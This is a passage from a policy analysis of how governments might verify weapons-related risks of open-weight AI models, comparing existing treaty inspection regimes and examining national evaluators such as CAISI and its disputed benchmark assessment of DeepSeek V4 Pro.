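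This would help governments catch people who talk about their plans, but not someone who works alone and offline. Neither government could easily check the other's statement, because intelligence agencies rarely reveal how they know something or what they failed to find.

### How existing treaties check compliance

The weapons agreements rely on quite different methods of checking, and the most demanding one would suit AI developers better than AI users.

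Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons they hold and any industrial plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the declarations with what they find at the sites. A member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, although none is known to have done so. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stockpile. OPCW teams later found gaps in the declaration and concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined.

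A similar system for AI could require developers to declare large training runs and let inspectors test the resulting models before release. It would be practical because only a few companies can train a leading model. An AI agreement could leave small models alone, just as the chemical treaty doesn't try to inspect household chemicals such as bleach, but it would then miss people who retrain a large model at home.

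The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since the 1980s its members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. No treaty body checks the reports, and many members do not send one. A government could add a page on the biology tests it has run on open models. This would be useful, but readers would have to trust the government's account.

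A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and France each have a veto. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a banned programme and asked the Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A complaint about a Chinese or American AI model would probably divide the Council similarly.

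Under Resolution 1540, states report to a Security Council committee on the laws they have passed and how they enforce them. The committee's experts enter this information in a standard table for each country, but the committee does not inspect anything or rule on compliance. These reports would be the easiest place to start, since a government could describe its controls on model releases in its next one without any new agreement. A report could show that a law exists, but not that a particular model is safe.

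### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in getting countries to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) saw the speech as an opening for the convention. Negotiations on a binding verification protocol had collapsed in 2001, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the speech as an apparent reversal after more than two decades of American opposition. Russia quickly called the proposal "brilliant", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

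Trump proposed using AI to check on biological weapons programmes, not checking AI models themselves. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. But it could help them collect, compare and interpret information. For example, it might detect that a country's scientists had published research on a pathogen that its yearly report left out.

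Open weights might even help everyone trust such a system. Russia or China would have little reason to believe the conclusions of a model run on an American company's computers, but each could run a published model itself and check whether it produced the same result.

Very little has come of the proposal so far. On 15 December 2025 the United States held a lunchtime event at the UN in Geneva, where Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the main speech. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion.

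CBW Events (2025), which reports on the convention's meetings, found many aspects of the proposal unresolved but took DiNanno's presence as a sign of political attention.

The convention's members broadly agree that its 2027 review conference should set up a new working group on verification. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed that this group focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. The proposal would have left out Article III, which contains the ban on assistance, the promise that matters most for open-weight models.

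In August the United States raised questions about whether verification measures should be legally binding. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the delegates then settled almost all of the text on what the new group might discuss, using wording from Article I. When that session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on a different subject. The last session was due to begin on 7 December 2026, and Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 review conference, warned that the process could implode without an agreement there. Even an agreement would lead only to more talks in 2027, and the Biological Weapons Convention would still have no inspectors.

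### When the promoter is also the tester

Until an international body can check models, other countries will depend largely on national evaluators, whose governments often want the models to succeed.

In the United States, the Commerce Department both promotes open models and tests models for danger. The White House asked the department's NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models, while its CAISI does the testing. Both answer to the commerce secretary. CAISI's own duties are also mixed. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the six tasks that Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025, which include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, serving as the industry's main contact in government, and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards.

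Part of the danger is that officials will delay publishing a result. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by someone who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do. An unfavourable report on an American model would be more awkward for the department than that report on a Chinese one. A fixed deadline for publication would make delay harder.

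Mistral's main supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office, is more independent of the government promoting the company, since it owns no shares in Mistral and does not answer to French ministers. However, it is also meant to encourage AI development in Europe, and Mistral is Europe's best-known developer. France has its own evaluation institute, INESIA, founded in 2025. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat runs it with the economy ministry's directorate for business, so it is less independent of French industrial policy than the AI Office is.

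In China, the industry ministry promotes AI, and a research academy under it tests models. The commerce ministry drafts export controls and encourages open source in the same document. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support has played a substantial role in developing Chinese open-weight models, so officials have an interest in their success. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, has published tests of Chinese and foreign models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, but it also releases its own open-weight models. The most convincing sign of independence would be a ministry stopping a release because of weapons risk, but there appears to be no public record of a Chinese ministry doing so.

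### Disputes over CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI seems to have published more about Chinese open models than any other government evaluator, so its reports are the best guide to how much other countries might trust a national tester.

The clearest disagreement concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) judged in May that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek reported results roughly level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, highlighted CAISI's finding that the gap was growing. The average gap since January was four months on Epoch AI's general index.

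Much of the difference between CAISI and DeepSeek comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's own results show the model close to Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead of it in science and mathematics, but well behind in three other tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% |
| Olympiad-style science problems | 74% | 72% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 96–97% | 92–95% |
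| Hacking contests | 32% | 46% |
| Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| CAISI's own programming test | 44% | 60% |

CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, so the one reasoning test counted as much as all three mathematics tests combined. It also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only part of the test. The questions in the reasoning test and CAISI's programming test are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat those measurements.

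CAISI has good answers to the suspicion that it picked tests to make China look weak. It chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. Keeping questions secret also prevents developers from training on the answers, but it means foreign governments have to take the tests on trust.

CAISI's reports also cover matters unrelated to weapons. Its assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking reported that the model was heavily censored in Chinese and had been downloaded less than 5% as often as gpt-oss in its first month. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to study the adoption of foreign models and international competition. Lutnick later presented the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence of American leadership, although it was labeled preliminary. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether CAISI's purpose is to measure danger or to promote American companies.

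CAISI did not measure whether DeepSeek V4 Pro could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and for a weapons commitment that omission matters more than the number of months. CAISI has shown that it can test a foreign model quickly and explain its methods, but it does not appear to have published a comparable assessment of an American open-weight model. Other countries would have more reason to trust CAISI if it published an unfavorable result about one.

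### Joint and outside testing

Involving evaluators from several countries would reduce the conflict of interest. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 one week after Moonshot launched the model. A writer in Just Security wants to make such assessments routine through an international network in which ten governments already share testing methods. Evaluators from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan could also take part. The writer thinks Beijing would find joint results harder to dismiss as protectionism. The same article estimates that a properly staffed CAISI would cost $60 million a year.

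They might be, but China does not belong to the network, and the same article calls for the United States to weaken Chinese AI developers. If a group of American partners tested Chinese models, Beijing would probably see the group as one side of a dispute.

A more balanced arrangement would have Chinese evaluators test Ergo, American evaluators test Kimi, and a third country such as Singapore test both. The OPCW already does something similar when it splits a chemical sample between at least two approved laboratories in different countries. A model's digital fingerprint would prove that every team had tested the same files. The teams could exchange results without the questions or answers, to avoid giving weapons knowledge to a rival. Each side would still have to trust that the other had tested hard enough, which is difficult to prove without revealing the methods.

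Private evaluators could also do the checking. Hopkins wants independent organisations to run biosecurity tests to common standards, focused on pandemic risk. Groups such as SecureBio and SaferAI have no national industry to protect, but they may depend on developers for early access. The auditors that six American companies promised to hire by the end of 2026 will have a more obvious conflict of interest, because the companies they examine will presumably pay them.

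Governments do not need a treaty to test models whose weights are already public. Beijing could publish its own assessment of Ergo next month, and Washington could check whether it was right. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons as disconnected from reality, and the slow progress in Geneva supports that view of formal treaties.
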